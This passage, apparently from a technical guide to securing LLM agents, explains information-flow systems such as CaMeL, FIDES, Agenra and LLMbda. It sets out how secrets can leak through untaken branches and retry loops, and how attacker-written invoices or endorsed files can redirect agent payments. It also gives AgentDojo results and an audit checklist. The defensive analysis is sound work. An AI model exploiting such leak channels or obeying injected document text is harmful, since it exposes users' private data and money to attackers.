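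The developer should also check how the agent completed each task. One banking task asked the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the untrusted transaction descriptions in variables, so the planner did not read them. The planner changed the password because one amount was high, and the benchmark counted the task as complete.

A policy change calls for new tests of both security and utility. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The software uses the first permission on its list that fits, and B's permission is listed before A's. Somebody then widens B's permission to cover either object. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and has only A's permission left. The edit only loosened the policy, but the agent can now delete A twice,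 which was forbidden, and can no longer delete B after A, which was legitimate.

Agenra checks whether a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. In a test on 51 revisions written by its designers, it approved all 21 that preserved those sequences and none of the others. An approved revision can still be unsafe because it may allow new sequences. For example, raising the limit on sending a report from one to two keeps every old task working but also allows a second send.

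### A leak through a branch that does not run

Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and label tracking can fail in ways few testers would expect. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe one such flaw in CaMeL, which runs a program written by the planner and labels every value in it. Researchers have known the general problem since the 1970s. It needs a secret s, which is true or false, and two public values, t and r, which both start as true. The program has two steps:

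1. If s is true, set t to false.
2. If t is true, set r to false.

| s | Step 1 | Step 2 | Final value of r | Label of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Sets t to false and labels it secret | Does nothing | True | Public |
| False | Does nothing, so t stays true and public | Sets r to false | False | Public |

In both rows r ends up equal to s, but r's label is public. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when an assignment that depends on a secret runs. When s is true, r keeps its value because an assignment did not run, so CaMeL leaves r's label public. A later step can use r to decide whether to send a message, and the policy check will allow it.

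A standard remedy is to stop the program if it tries to change a public value inside a branch that depends on a secret. Here the program would stop at step 1 when s is true and finish when s is false, so anyone who can see whether it finished still learns s.

Garby and colleagues also found a simpler gap, in which CaMeL treated text as trusted even after a program had inserted an untrusted value into it.

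### How retries multiply a leak

Most label-tracking systems let a program leak about one bit per run by whether it finishes. The leak becomes serious when the program is restarted repeatedly. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary retry loop that does not track labels, so each attempt starts with a clean record even though a secret may have determined whether the previous one failed.

If each attempt tests a different bit of the secret, k attempts can reveal k bits, so 22 attempts would be enough to reveal Priya's revenue figure. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes to the next attempt, but without a formal guarantee. The developer needs to know what can restart a failed run, how often, and whether the new run keeps the old labels.

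### What FIDES deliberately leaves out

The gaps in FIDES are deliberate. Its confidentiality guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers data that the agent copies but not the choices it makes. Let g be the combined effect of one particular sequence of tool calls on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ and d₂ look the same to an outsider, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) also look the same.

The definition uses the same g on both sides. If Priya's figures lead the agent to make different calls, the result is two different functions, which the definition never compares. So choosing between the Thursday and Friday replies according to her revenue does not violate explicit secrecy.

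The other gap is the exception for yes-or-no answers and other small values. Garby and colleagues consider both gaps defensible but hard to audit. Suppose a log shows that the agent took a yes-or-no answer from Priya's mail and used it in a call. An auditor cannot tell from the log whether this was the answer the developer meant to allow or one bit of Priya's revenue.

The published experiments do not resolve this, because Costa and colleagues did not test restricted answers. They also hid data in variables only when it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. A developer who allows restricted answers can make them easier to review by recording the source and destination of each one.

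### A machine-checked interpreter

Garby and colleagues' alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. Code the model writes runs under the label of the conversation that produced it. The interpreter is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs.

The main theorem establishes noninterference for every LLMbda program, including programs that a model generates during a run. A second theorem connects this result to the actual interpreter that calls the model, so the proof covers more than a simplified version of it. Together they rule out the kind of tracking mistake found in CaMeL. The exact property is termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, and both qualifiers limit the guarantee.

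"Probabilistic" means the theorem compares how likely each visible result is under two different secrets. Applying the theorem to the real interpreter requires assuming that each reply depends only on the conversation and chance. That assumption would fail if a provider's server let one customer's requests affect another customer's replies.

"Termination-insensitive" means that a secret may still affect whether the program finishes. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of the visible results under two secrets, and let div be the probability that a run does not finish. Then

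Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2,

where Δ is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities of each result. If every run finishes, the right-hand side is 0 and the probabilities are identical. If 10% of runs stop under one secret and none under the other, Δ is at most 5%. For an observer who can also see which runs stopped, the difference is 10%.

The test agent, RANDORI, avoids CaMeL's retry problem by writing and correcting a program on invented data, so the errors reveal nothing private. It then writes a final version and runs it on the real data without retrying. The problem would return if an operator automatically restarted the whole agent after a failure, because the restart would happen outside the program that the theorem covers.

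A program must use an instruction called `endorse` to relabel untrusted data as trusted, so a reviewer can find every exception by searching for that word. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing data never weakens the protection of secrets, whatever an attacker writes. Code built from untrusted text cannot use `endorse` to make its own results trusted, unless an earlier step has already endorsed that text.

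They also describe a version of `endorse` that accepts only values from a fixed list. If the list has eight values, an attacker should be able to control at most three bits (log₂ 8), though they have not formally proved this bound. This version would not work for account numbers, which do not come from a short list.

### Results on the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues tested RANDORI on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with nine attacks on each. They ran every combination three times on each of three models, and the attack succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

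| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RANDORI, checks on | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| RANDORI, checks on, no endorsement | Not tested | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | Not tested | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | Not tested | 37.5% |

RANDORI matched CaMeL's utility when CaMeL ran without policy checks, and turning the checks on cut CaMeL's utility roughly in half. But with only 16 different tasks, the margins of error are about 20 percentage points or more, so the match means only that the test could not distinguish the two systems. The comparison with CaMeL's checks on is also biased in RANDORI's favour, because RANDORI enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and less strictly. The results do not show how much of the utility gap comes from these looser rules.

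The banking tools were simulations written in LLMbda. The theorem would not cover real tools, and their developer would still have to label the tools' data correctly and put checks on every sensitive action.

### How an attack can succeed without breaking the theorem

Both successful attacks relied on the endorsed payment file, whose contents the attacker had replaced. The theorem still held, because it does not guarantee that endorsed data is genuine.

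*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends relative security from leaks to actions, which provides a way to classify such cases. The test is whether the reference agent, which never obeys injected text, could have taken the same actions after reading some other document. In the example, a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the attacker can write the invoice.

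| Injected instruction | Could the reference agent do the same? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Change the payee to Mallory | Yes, if the invoice named Mallory as payee | Accepted |
| Also pay Mallory £1,000 | No, because it makes only one payment | Violation |
| Delete Bob's email afterwards | No, because it deletes nothing | Violation |

An attacker who can write the invoice can redirect the payment without a prompt injection if the plan takes the payee from an email. The developer has to fix the plan, for example by using bank details from a record that strangers cannot edit.

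### Why separate guarantees do not add up

A pipeline often combines several safeguards, each with its own test or proof. According to Lahjouji and Colaco, the most important technical gap in agent privacy is the lack of a method for combining these guarantees. Suppose a salary goes from a database into an agent's notes and then to another agent. The release from the database may have been permitted, and the notes may be secure against outsiders, but neither guarantee covers who receives the salary at the end. None of the benchmarks in their survey tracks data through all these stages under one policy, so a pipeline can pass a separate test for each stage and still leak private data.

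The guarantees also take different forms. Access control allows or denies each request. Differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics, limits how much the result can depend on any one person's record. This privacy loss is measured by a number, ε, and two releases with losses ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. A decision to let an agent open a file has no ε, so it can't be included in that total.

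Information can also get lost between safeguards. In Zheng and Yang's example, a gateway approves a payment to a merchant's alias, and another component replaces the alias with a bank account. If that component is compromised, it can insert the attacker's account and sign the result. The signature is genuine, and the tool and amount match what the gateway approved. CONTINUITY prevents this by requiring a separate signed record that links the alias to the account.

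More generally, CONTINUITY requires each component to declare what it assumes about its input, what it guarantees about its output, which fields it must preserve and which changes it may make. Two components fit together if the first one's guarantees satisfy the second one's assumptions. This helps prevent tampering and misuse of authority, but Zheng and Yang do not claim that it stops hidden channels.

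Permitted actions can also add up to a violation without any tampering. When Pandey and colleagues tested an agent running on an open model, its combined actions exceeded the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs, even though each action was permitted. A guard that checked only the user's intent made no measurable difference, while one that accounted for the combination of actions eliminated the violations.

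Even two properties of the same system may not combine. Dongol compares a lookup service that runs partly on an untrusted machine with a reference version that runs entirely in protected hardware. The reference version has a debug mode that the untrusted machine can switch on.

| Version | Reveals the private search key | Answers the request |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, debug mode on | Yes | No |
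| Reference, debug mode off | No | Yes |
| Deployed service | Yes | Yes |

The deployed service leaks the key while appearing to work normally, which the reference version never does in a single run. The service still passes separate confidentiality and integrity tests, because the reference version can leak the same key in one run and give the same answer in another. Dongol's stricter property, relative robustness, requires the same reference runs to account for both the leak and the answer.

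The developer of Alex's assistant can avoid part of this problem by defining one property for the whole pipeline in terms of what Marco receives, and testing whether it holds at that point. A guarantee for one component can help explain why a test failed, but it cannot replace testing the whole pipeline.

### Evidence to ask for

Lahjouji and Colaco note that nobody has defined what would count as sufficient proof that an agent complied with a privacy policy. In the meantime, an auditor can ask for:

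- the guarantee in writing, with its assumptions and the person responsible for each trusted part
- the list of paths, with traffic records to compare it against
- the scripted tests, with results observed at the destination, and a second set of results with each check switched off in turn
- paired runs that differ only in the secret, covering refusals, retries and logs
- every rule that releases private data or marks untrusted data as trusted, and how often the pipeline used it
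- for any proof, the exact theorem, the code it covers and the parts it takes on trust (Agenra's core has machine-checked proofs, for example, but the Python code that translates policies for it does not)
- utility on the organisation's own tasks, measured with the same settings as the security tests
- the software and policy versions behind each result, and the tests repeated after every change to a tool, a rule or a retry setting.
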